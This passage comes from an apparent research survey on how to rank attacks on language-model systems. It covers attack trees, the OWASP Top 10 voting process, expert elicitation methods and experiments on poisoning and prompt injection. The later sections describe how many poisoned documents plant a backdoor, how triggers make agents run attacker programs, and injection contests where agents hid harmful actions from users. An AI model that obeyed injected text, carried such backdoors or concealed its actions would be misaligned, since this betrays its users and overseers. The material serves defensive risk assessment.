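| Jailbreak by a user | The user gets past the model's refusals (0.5), and the chat can reach other customers' records (0.02) | 0.01 |
| Data poisoning | Planted material enters the training data (0.05), the model learns the backdoor (0.5), the trigger reaches the model (0.4) and the assistant is able to send records out (0.5) | 0.005 |

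Injection ranks first, with four times the probability of a jailbreak and eight times that of poisoning. But if the chance that the assistant obeys injected text is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the probability of injection falls to 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.004, and it ranks last.

The ranking changes where injection ties with another attack, which happens with the jailbreak when the chance of obeying is 0.025 and with poisoning when it is 0.0125. Two analysts could therefore disagree ninefold, with estimates of 0.1 and 0.9, and still produce the same ranking, but estimates of 0.02 and 0.03 would put different attacks first.

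The result can also change when the success rates of different steps are correlated across companies. Suppose that in half of all companies the assistant obeys injected text 19% of the time and can send records out 90% of the time, while in the other half the figures are 1% and 10%. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.5, so multiplying them gives 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04. The true average across companies is 0.8 × (0.19 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1) / 2, or about 0.069.

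An analyst's general caution lowers the result more for routes with more steps. Someone who halves every estimate in the table cuts the jailbreak's result to a quarter and poisoning's to a sixteenth, so the gap between them grows from twofold to eightfold. An analyst can also lower a route's result by accident by splitting it into more steps. Adding a step with a chance of 0.5 halves the result unless the analyst raises the other estimates to compensate.

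The ranking of attacks also doesn't translate directly into a ranking of defences, because one control can weaken more than one attack class. Injection and poisoning share their last step, which is sending records out. If the company restricts the assistant so that the chance of this step is 0.05, injection falls to 0.004 and poisoning to 0.0005, which leaves the jailbreak in first place. A team looking only at a list of classes could easily miss this shared benefit.

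### A different goal

Now suppose the harm is that a stranger obtains usable instructions for something dangerous. A jailbreak no longer requires access to anyone's records, the step that made it unlikely to succeed. The stranger only has to get past the refusals (0.5) and receive an answer accurate enough to use (0.4), so the chance of success is 0.2.

An attacker using injection would email the assistant a request for the instructions. To succeed, the assistant has to read the text (0.8), obey it (0.1), override its training to refuse (0.5) and answer accurately (0.4), so the attack has a 0.016 chance of success. An attack using a poisoned model requires the same first three steps as before and then an accurate answer, so its chance is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.004.

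| Route | Records leave the company | Records leave, but the assistant obeys only 1% of the time | Dangerous instructions reach a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Jailbreak by a user | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Data poisoning | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

An attack tree ranks routes to a chosen goal. It can't rank attack classes in general, so Schneier tells analysts to draw a separate tree for each goal. Mantel and Probst (2019) argue that even a single stated goal allows several sensible criteria for success. For example, one analyst might count the theft of a single record as success, while another might count only the theft of the whole database.

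To combine the two trees, someone has to decide how bad each harm is. If losing the records counts as 1 and releasing dangerous instructions counts as x, the expected harm is 0.04 + 0.016x for injection and 0.01 + 0.2x for a jailbreak. Injection ranks first only if x is below about 0.16, meaning that releasing the instructions is less than about a sixth as bad as losing the records. The choice of x is a value judgement that more accurate leaf estimates would not settle.

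### Experiments on analysts

*A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) is the closest test of whether people draw the same tree. The participants were 102 students, 53 in computer science and 49 mostly in law, governance and policy, who used attack-defence trees, which add countermeasures to the attacks. In one task, the researchers described an existing tree in writing and asked students to draw a tree from the description without adding anything.

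Of the 89 trees the students submitted, 57 (64%) matched the original on seven counts, including the number of attack steps, AND nodes and levels. Most of the other 32 differed on only a few counts. The two groups of students did about equally well.

This is encouraging, but the students only had to recover the structure of a description that already contained every attack, whereas an analyst assessing a real assistant has to think of the attacks. The counts are also a rough measure of similarity, since trees with the same number of nodes can describe different attacks and, under Mauw and Oostdijk's definition, trees with different numbers of nodes can describe the same attacks. Schiele and Gadyatskaya chose the counts because they knew of no established measure of distance between trees.

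Their study also found that the computer science students answered 70% of questions about leaves correctly, while the others answered 40% correctly. This could affect estimates, because someone who can't reliably pick out the leaves may assign values to the wrong parts of the tree.

Experiments with other methods suggest that analysts often find different threats. Schiele and Gadyatskaya describe a study by Scandariato and colleagues in which computer science students used STRIDE, a common checklist of threat types. The students found threats that were largely correct but missed many others. If a system has twenty real threats and two analysts each find ten at random, they will share only about five. Their attack trees would then have different branches, and an attack class that one analyst ranked first might be missing from the other's tree.

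The format may affect how well people identify threats. Labunets and colleagues compared CORAS, which represents risks in diagrams, with a text-based method in an experiment with 28 master's students. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) reports that the visual method was better for identifying threats and the textual one was slightly better for working out security requirements. However, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) cites another comparison that found tables and diagrams statistically equivalent in actual and perceived efficacy.

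Tables seem to be better than diagrams for reading a finished assessment. *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* describes an experiment in which 61 professionals, with nine years of experience on average, answered questions about security risks presented as a table, a diagram with text labels or a diagram made of icons. People who used the table found more of the correct answers and gave fewer wrong ones, and labels improved results over icons alone, according to *Model comprehension for security risk assessment*. A team might therefore draw a tree to find attacks and then put the estimates in a table for others to check.

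Other studies measured whether people understand trees and like using them. *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2024) found good understanding among 25 participants. In *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability*, Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025) had 38 students draw attack-defence trees, CORAS diagrams and attack graphs, which show how an attacker can move a system from one state to another. The students worked from the same news articles, and the three methods did not differ significantly in acceptability. The researchers measured effort, diagram quality and the students' opinions, but not whether different students' diagrams agreed.

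None of these experiments tested whether analysts give the same leaf the same value, which is the kind of agreement that matters most in the customer-records example. Such agreement may be hard to reach, because *AADT* (Messe and Shaked, 2025) notes that information is often easier to get about intermediate nodes than about leaves. A company might know how often test injections extract a record from its assistant without knowing which step stopped the failed ones. Analysts who lack data on the leaves have to rely on expert estimates or on success rates from attack experiments on other systems.

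### Trees for language model systems

The most detailed recent application is to a healthcare assistant that can use patients' records and outside tools. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) drew a tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and blocking access to them. For most leaves, they found a published CVE that resembled the step and reused its CVSS metric values to calculate how easy the step is. An OR node takes the score of its easiest child, and an AND node takes the score of its hardest. They add the harm only at the root.

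The resulting scores barely rank the attacks. Of the 15 main branches in the three trees, 13 score 7.5, including injection, model tampering and theft of a user's session. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that the scores are so similar because they assigned every goal a single High loss and because most of the attacks work easily over a network. They warn against treating equal scores as equal risks and consider the trees more useful for comparing defences.

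An AND node takes the score of its hardest stage, which limits that use too. Securing all five ways an attacker could control what the model reads lowers injection's score from 7.5 to 5.3. Also requiring a person to approve high-impact actions leaves it at 5.3. If the scores were probabilities, a second barrier would normally reduce the chance of success further. Applying the same rule to the invented customer-records numbers gives 0.1 for injection, 0.05 for poisoning and 0.02 for the jailbreak, which puts poisoning above the jailbreak.

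Another of their rules makes the score depend on how finely an analyst divides the tree. An injection's complexity is Low if most of the ways to prepare for it have Low complexity, and High if there is a tie. Four of the five ways in their tree are Low, and the fifth, intercepting web traffic, is High. If another analyst split interception into four variants, all High, the tie would reduce the score from 7.5 to 5.9, even though the attacker would still have all the same options, including the easiest.

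In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), the same researchers also assessed the first goal on a simpler scale, from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain). They based the ratings on the technical effort and medical knowledge each attack requires.

| Branch | CVSS-based score | Likelihood, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 7.5 | 4 |
| Poor management of model sessions | 7.5 | 3–4 |
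| Errors in coordinating tasks | 7.5 | 2–3 |
| Model tampering, including poisoning | 7.5 | 2–3 |
| Interception of web traffic | 5.9 | 3 |

Interception ranks last on one scale but equal to or above model tampering on the other. The goal, the system and the researchers are the same, and each branch leads to the same harm, so the difference comes from how the researchers rated ease. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that if developers made the prompt interface more secure, poisoning or session theft could become the main route to a misdiagnosis. They plan to ask healthcare and security professionals to check their results. Neither paper tests whether other analysts would draw the same trees or choose the same values.

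Software could reduce disagreement about how to draw an attack. *ATAG* (2025) extends MulVAL, a tool that builds attack graphs from facts and logical rules, to applications in which several AI agents work together. Two analysts who enter the same facts and rules should get the same graph, though they may still disagree about the facts. The researchers demonstrated the tool on two applications, but these demonstrations don't test whether analysts agree.

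Language models can also draw the graphs, but different models divide the same attack differently. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), five models produced graphs of the same security exercise with between 4 and 8 nodes. Each graph had one vulnerability node, so the graphs differed in the surrounding detail. The largest included trial and error and writing a final report, which an attacker might not need. If an analyst counted four extra nodes as necessary steps, each with a 0.8 chance of success, the attack's estimated chance of success would fall by 59%.

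### Finding the estimate that matters

The main advantage of a tree is that analysts can trace a disagreement about the ranking to particular leaves. Suppose one analyst uses the original customer-records numbers. A second lowers the chance that the assistant reads the attacker's text from 0.8 to 0.4 and the chance that it obeys from 0.1 to 0.02, and raises the chance that planted material enters the training data from 0.05 to 0.06. The second analyst gets 0.01 for the jailbreak, 0.006 for poisoning and 0.004 for injection, which moves injection from first to last.

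They can find the cause by putting the second analyst's values into the first analyst's tree one at a time.

| Value changed | Injection | Jailbreak | Poisoning | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.005 | Injection |
| Assistant reads the text: 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | Injection |
| Planted material enters training: 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.006 | Injection |
| Assistant obeys the text: 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.005 | Jailbreak |

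Only the disagreement about how often the assistant obeys injected text would by itself change which attack ranks first. The analysts can therefore test that and postpone the argument about training data. Comparing CVSS vectors also shows which answers differ, but many of those disputes are about definitions, such as whether a routine question to Copilot counts as user interaction. The disputed leaf in the attack tree is a claim about how the assistant behaves, so an experiment can help settle it.

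Changing one value at a time can miss disagreements that matter only in combination, so the analysts should also change values in pairs. They need to draw their trees separately before comparing them. Schneier advises giving a finished tree to someone else, who can add missing attacks. That makes the tree more complete, but the second person is likely to adopt many of the first analyst's assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the ranking is reliable.

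## Surveys, votes and structured expert elicitation

Analysts who have no measurements for the leaves of an attack tree have to ask experts for estimates. Most published rankings of attacks on language models come from asking people directly which attacks matter most, without using a tree. The best known is OWASP's Top 10, which has had three editions. Prompt injection comes first in all of them, but the order of the other entries in the 2023 and 2025 lists matches little better than chance.

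### How OWASP compiles the Top 10

Steve Wilson, the project's founder, generated the first draft of the list with ChatGPT in spring 2023. He had it summarise research papers, then gave it a few entries from OWASP's list for web applications and asked for a similar list for language models, as he recounts in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. According to version 1.1 of the list (OWASP, 2023), a team of nearly 500 volunteers, just over 125 of them active contributors, then brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting.

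Preparing the 2025 edition took most of 2024. Under OWASP's April 2024 timetable, members would vote on the existing entries, propose new ones, vote on those, merge overlapping entries and then vote on the ranking. The list had 34 candidates by June, according to OWASP's June 2024 newsletter, and 12 by October. OWASP sent the final ballot to the whole community in its October 2024 newsletter, and each voter picked ten of the twelve.

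A ballot like this measures how widely people accept an entry, not how serious they think it is. Suppose 100 people vote. An attack that all of them consider the tenth worst gets 100 votes, while one that 95 consider the worst and 5 leave out gets 95. If votes alone decide the order, the attack that most voters consider milder ranks higher. OWASP's call for votes doesn't explain how the ballots became a ranking, so the organisers may have used other information too.

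The vote is also about risk, which is broader than severity. OWASP's July 2024 newsletter describes the list as a guide to which risks people should worry about when they deploy a language model application. Voters with different applications in mind could therefore vote differently even if they agreed about every attack.

Merging candidates can matter as much as voting on them. Two of the 2024 candidates concerned leaks of the system prompt. The July newsletter suggested dividing the problem among three existing entries, but it became a separate entry, in seventh place. Wilson says in OWASP's November 2024 newsletter that the document is meant to get people thinking about the risks and was never a set of mutually exclusive categories. Overlap is reasonable in a teaching document, but it makes the ranks hard to interpret, because an entry can lose votes to another that covers the same attack.

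### Three editions compared

*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by Invicti, which sells security testing tools, gives each entry's position in the latest two editions. Several entries changed names after 2023.

| Entry | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Insecure Output Handling, later Improper Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Training Data Poisoning, later Data and Model Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
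| Model Denial of Service, later Unbounded Consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure Plugin Design | 7 | – | – |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Overreliance, later Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Model Theft | 10 | – | – |
| System Prompt Leakage, later Hidden Context Exposure | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |

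Kendall's tau measures how far two orders agree. It takes every pair of entries, counts the pairs that both lists put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders and divides by the total:

tau = (same order − opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0, on average, for random ones. Eight entries appear in both the 2023 and 2025 lists when renamed entries are matched as in the table, which makes 28 pairs. Of these, 18 are in the same order in both lists and 10 are reversed, so tau is (18 − 10) / 28, or 0.29. Two random orders of eight entries would have a tau at least this high 20% of the time.

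Most of this weak agreement comes from prompt injection. Without it, the lists agree on 11 pairs and disagree on 10, and tau falls to 0.05. Between the 2023 and 2026 lists, tau is exactly 0 with prompt injection and −0.33 without it. The two latest editions are closer. They share all ten entries and agree on 33 of 45 pairs, for a tau of 0.47. Random orders would match or exceed that about 4% of the time.

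The result also depends on how entries are matched between 2023 and 2025. Unbounded Consumption only partly matches Model Denial of Service, since it also covers running up an owner's costs and, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, cloning a model through queries. If it counts as a new entry, seven entries carry over and tau rises to 0.43.

Changed categories are therefore one explanation for the new order. They also make prompt injection's unbroken run in first place harder to interpret, because that category has grown. The 2023 edition described direct injection as "also known as 'jailbreaking'". By 2026 the entry also covered instructions hidden in images or audio and instructions that persist in an agent's memory.

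The threats changed too. An engineer at Keeper Security told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that most applications were chat windows or single-step tools when OWASP first drew up the list. By 2026, agents with memory that use tools and act over many steps had become normal. Excessive Agency rose from eighth to sixth to third over the same period, as one would expect if voters were responding to changes in the technology.

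The voters may also have changed their opinions, or different people may have voted. OWASP's announcement of the 2025 list credits a larger and more diverse group of contributors. Wilson said in ReversingLabs' *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2.0* that data privacy was at the top of people's concerns in a survey for that edition. Sensitive Information Disclosure then rose from sixth to second.

OWASP could separate some of these explanations by randomly assigning half of its voters the 2023 definitions and the other half the current ones, in the same month. Any consistent difference between the two rankings would come from the categories, because the threats and the mix of voters would be the same. Asking some of the 2023 voters to rank the old entries again would help show whether individuals had changed their minds.

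An attack can drop in rank without becoming less serious. Improper Output Handling fell from second to tenth in three editions while its definition grew. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the latest fall happened because everything above it got more urgent, "not because output handling got safe". Unlike a list of ranks, a list of scores could show whether an attack had become less serious or others had become more serious.

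### A vote with a quarter share of data

In 2026 OWASP added incident data to its vote. It collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and its classifiers sorted the 6,639 (86%) that had enough detail. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. ReversingLabs reports that the organisers kept the vote dominant because a single noisy year of incidents could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

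Because prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, its first place depends on how OWASP combined the two sources. If OWASP had averaged ranks, prompt injection would have got at best

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

If OWASP had averaged plain ranks, Sensitive Information Disclosure, which Invicti calls the one entry where vote and incidents fully agree, would have averaged 2 and taken first place. Prompt injection would have kept the lead only if the vote had counted for more than 90%. OWASP must therefore have combined something else, such as vote totals in which injection had a large lead. That may well be the better method, because it keeps information that ranks lose, but readers can't work out the final list from the two orders and the weights alone.

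In OWASP's announcement, Wilson describes the new method as testing the community's expertise against real incidents. The combined ranking isn't such a test, because the vote makes up three quarters of it. It is more useful to compare the vote with the incident record before the two are combined. They differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, and which moved up only from ninth to seventh.

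### Surveys of practitioners

Practitioners in other surveys don't always put prompt injection first. In an undated online poll, *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, Gartner asked 169 people which of the 2023 entries concerned them most for the immediate future. The percentages add up to 178%, so people could evidently choose more than one entry.

| Entry | Chosen by | OWASP rank, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure output handling | 40% | 2 |
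| Sensitive information disclosure | 29% | 6 |
| Training data poisoning | 21% | 3 |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | 19% | 5 |
| Insecure plugin design | 19% | 7 |
| Model denial of service | 15% | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 13% | 1 |
| Excessive agency | 9% | 8 |
| Overreliance | 9% | 9 |
| Model theft | 4% | 10 |

About 22 of the 169 people chose prompt injection, which puts it seventh. Otherwise the poll resembles OWASP's list fairly closely. The two orders agree on 32 pairs, disagree on 11 and have 2 ties, for a tau of 0.47. Six of the 11 disagreements involve prompt injection, and tau is 0.67 without it. In the comparison between OWASP's own editions, by contrast, prompt injection was the main thing the lists had in common.

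The wording could explain some of the gap. Someone who already spends heavily on injection defences may not be very concerned about injection "for the immediate future" but could still call it the most serious risk in general. Many respondents may also have known little about injection. The poll doesn't report respondents' experience, so its results can't separate these explanations.

An older survey put poisoning first. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist, or one person who did both jobs, at each of 28 organisations. They went through a list of eleven attacks and asked each organisation to choose the one that would affect it most.

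| Attack | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes) | 2 |
| Five other attacks | 0 |

The published counts add up to 29, one more than the 28 organisations surveyed, so at least one count is wrong. The survey is also small. Ten organisations chose poisoning and six chose model stealing, but if organisations were equally likely to choose either, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time. The survey is therefore weak evidence that practitioners in general ranked poisoning above stealing.

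The categories affect this ranking too, because a survey that allows one choice per organisation splits the votes for any concern it lists as several options. A backdoor planted through training data is a form of poisoning, and counting the two together gives 14 choices. Model inversion and membership inference both expose private data, and together they have 7, which would put privacy attacks ahead of model stealing.

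Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning led mainly because of a famous incident rather than its severity. In 2016, users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post offensive messages. One financial company said it was worried that its own recommendations could suffer an "attack on Tay". Only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so many of the others may have chosen the attack they had heard of.

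Prompt injection wasn't among the eleven options, since the survey took place before companies were selling assistants built on large language models. Omissions like this can last, because later researchers reuse earlier lists. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners about the six attacks ranked most relevant in Kumar and colleagues' survey. An attack that no organisation chose in 2020 could not rank highly in 2022, even if practitioners had come to worry about it. If the same attack ranked near the top in both surveys, the agreement would be weaker confirmation than if the lists had been chosen separately.

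### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

A vote or poll counts each person's choice. In structured elicitation, experts estimate defined quantities and state how uncertain they are, with fixed rules for discussion and for combining the answers.

The oldest widely used method is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A facilitator sends the same questions to each panel member, who answers privately. The facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, usually the median, the spread and the reasons people gave for unusually high or low answers. The members revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle. Anonymity is meant to stop a senior or forceful member from dominating the panel.

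Suppose five experts estimate how often a particular assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email, which was the decisive leaf in the customer-records attack tree. In the first round they answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The summary shows that the expert who said 30% was thinking of an assistant with no filter, and that the one who said 1% was counting only attacks in which data leaves the company. After the question is clarified, they answer 2%, 3%, 5%, 6% and 10% in the second round.

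The median is 5% in both rounds, but the highest answer fell from thirty times the lowest in the first round to five times in the second. In that tree, injection ranks above the jailbreak only if the assistant obeys more than 2.5% of the time. Two of the five experts gave answers below 2.5% in the first round and only one did in the second, so the panel has moved towards agreement on the ranking.

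The IDEA protocol is named for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first study the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss them openly, which Delphi normally avoids. After the discussion, each expert makes a second private estimate, without having to agree with the group, and the facilitator averages these estimates.

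For a quantity, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes first is meant to stop people from fixing on one number and then adding a narrow margin. Since experts choose their own confidence levels, the facilitator converts all the ranges to the same level before comparing them:

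new lower limit = best − (best − lowest) × (target confidence / stated confidence)

new upper limit = best + (highest − best) × (target confidence / stated confidence)

For example, an expert might give a range of 2% to 12%, a best estimate of 5% and a confidence of 60%. Converting to 80% confidence widens the range to 1% to 14.3%. This rough rule assumes that the width of the range grows in proportion to confidence.

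Open discussion should be especially useful for attacks on language models because so many disagreements are about definitions, such as whether jailbreaks count as prompt injection. Two people who define a term differently would never find out in an OWASP vote, but they probably would in an IDEA discussion, and the facilitator could then rewrite the question before the second estimate.

### Cooke's classical model

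Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by how well they answer calibration questions, whose answers the facilitator knows but the experts don't. One such question might be how many of 500 emails with injected instructions succeeded against a named assistant in an unpublished test.

For each question, an expert gives three values that they believe the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert judges uncertainty well, over many questions about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

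The calibration score measures how far the actual shares (s) are from these expected shares (p). With N questions,

D = Σ s × ln(s / p)

and the score is the probability that a chi-square variable, a standard quantity in statistical testing, with three degrees of freedom would exceed 2 × N × D. A high score means that chance could easily explain the gap between the expert's results and perfect calibration. A low score means that the expert is probably overconfident, underconfident or biased in one direction.

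Suppose three experts answer ten questions. For Expert A, the true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 times in the four ranges. Then

D = 0.2 × ln(0.1 / 0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4 / 0.45) = 0.044

2 × 10 × 0.044 = 0.89

and the calibration score is 0.83. The model multiplies this by an information score, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. The information scores below are invented.

| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Inside the 5%–95% limits | Calibration | Information | Product |
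|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.4 | 0.004 |

C gives the most precise answers and is wrong most often. The model gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off, here 0.05, which excludes C. A gets 80% of the weight and B gets 20%.

The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose the experts' mean estimates of how often the assistant obeys injected text are 1.5% for A, 4% for B and 20% for C. Equal weights give a combined estimate of 8.5%, which is above the 2.5% threshold, so injection ranks first in the customer-records tree. Cooke's weights give 2.0%, below the threshold, so the jailbreak ranks first.

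Ten questions are too few to identify the best experts reliably. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time would still miss three or more out of ten in 7% of tests. An overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time would do as well as A, with at least eight inside, in 38% of tests. More questions reduce this noise but take more of the experts' time.

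*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when the same questions were used to set the weights and test the result. That comparison favours performance weights, because they reflect luck as well as skill in each expert's answers. The advantage was smaller when Colson and Cooke set the weights on some questions and tested them on others.

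The evidence supports weighting experts when good calibration questions exist, but these are harder to write for language models than for many other subjects. Developers release new models every few months, so an answer about last year's model may not hold for this year's. Published results also make poor questions, because an expert might remember the number without being able to judge a new case. A facilitator would need new, unpublished tests on systems like the one the panel is assessing. Someone who can run those tests could often measure part of the disputed quantity directly.

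### Discussion and conformity

Critics object that experts who see each other's answers may move towards the group without learning anything. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this on 144 people who answered factual questions several times. When participants could see others' estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective error didn't fall.

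This is good evidence against feeding back bare numbers, but weaker evidence against IDEA or Delphi with written reasons, because the participants saw no arguments and couldn't discover that they had understood a question differently. In the example with five experts, much of the change in their answers came from learning what the question meant. A panel can't tell from the final spread alone how much of its agreement came from better information.

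Calibration questions can help even if nobody uses them to weight the experts. A facilitator can ask them in both rounds and compare the answers with the known values. If the estimates get closer together and more accurate, the discussion has probably added information. If they only get closer together, the panel should also report its first-round spread, because the second-round spread alone would make the ranking look more certain than it is.

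Voters in OWASP's 2024 ballot had plenty of opportunity to conform to views they had already read. The July newsletter published the first-round results months before the final ballot and said that prompt injection had very high priority, "as expected". The October message inviting people to vote included a summary that stressed supply chains and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Supply Chain then rose from fifth to third, and a new entry on the databases used for such retrieval entered at eighth. The summary may have influenced voters or only described what they already thought.

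### Elicitation on AI and cyberattacks

The structured studies closest to this subject examine how AI helps attackers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a pilot by SaferAI, a French non-profit, in which experts estimated probabilities of harm using results from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks for AI systems.

The organisation then built nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each model divides an attack into steps, much as an attack tree does, and covers the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. A Delphi panel and language models acting as experts estimated how these quantities would change with an AI system's benchmark scores. A simulation combined the estimates and carried their uncertainty through to the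 result.

Simulated experts are cheap enough to use for hundreds of questions, and a facilitator can test them on calibration questions, as with human experts. But a panel of models may provide much less independent judgement than its size suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes, as Jafarikhah and colleagues found with software flaws.

SaferAI's estimates concern the damage that a model's hacking abilities might do, so they could help to rate a jailbreak that gives attackers those abilities. They don't cover an email that makes a company's assistant leak documents, or a backdoor in training data. No one appears to have published a ranking of attack classes on language models using a Delphi panel, the IDEA protocol or Cooke's model.

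OWASP's project comes closest to structured expert elicitation, since it has repeated rounds and hundreds of participants, but its 2024 ballot asked them to choose among overlapping categories. A voter's choice of ten entries also can't be proved right or wrong, unlike an estimate that a named assistant will obey 5% of injected emails. If a panel made such estimates for each attack class, other people could check the resulting ranking.

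## Attack experiments and recorded incidents

Experiments can check some expert estimates. Since 2025, researchers have run large experiments on data poisoning, prompt injection and jailbreaks, and all three have worked on recent models. The results can't be used to rank the classes, because the experiments measured different things. Records of real incidents can't be used either, because some classes are much more likely than others to leave a record.

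### How many documents it takes to poison a model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of documents needed to poison a model stayed about the same across the model sizes tested. Researchers had previously assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. For the study, the researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 documents and failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

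If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because the attacker has more places to plant them. But gibberish is a mild harm, and these models had not yet been trained to act as assistants. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor on models that had gone through later training on clean data. The models were agents that run commands on a user's computer, and the trigger was meant to make them run a program of the attacker's choice. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the program at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test prompts when the attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1%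 of the training text) and a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's files. The figure was 10.5% with a rare trigger that the attacker has to insert, and 1.4% with the rare trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run.

The 250-document result doesn't carry over to every backdoor, since ten times as many documents had only a slight effect when the aim was a harmful action.

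The evidence on model size also conflicts. In Hu and colleagues' tests with the natural trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues taught models to favour one company over a rival. Later training on clean data removed more of this bias from larger models. The smallest kept about 40% of it, while one about eleven times its size kept less than 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed.

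A poisoner also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of this for text posted as a comment on a randomly chosen web page. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters that developers use:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, though they only simulated the posting. At the same rate, 2,500 documents would take about 1.9 million pages, and 500,000 documents nearly 400 million. These figures could be too low, because the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words).

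### Competitions to hijack agents

The largest recent test of indirect prompt injection was a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Competitors succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

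Competitors could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. That is doubtful, because the attempts include beginners' failures and rough drafts, and a skilled attacker with a tested message might do considerably better. Competitors submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

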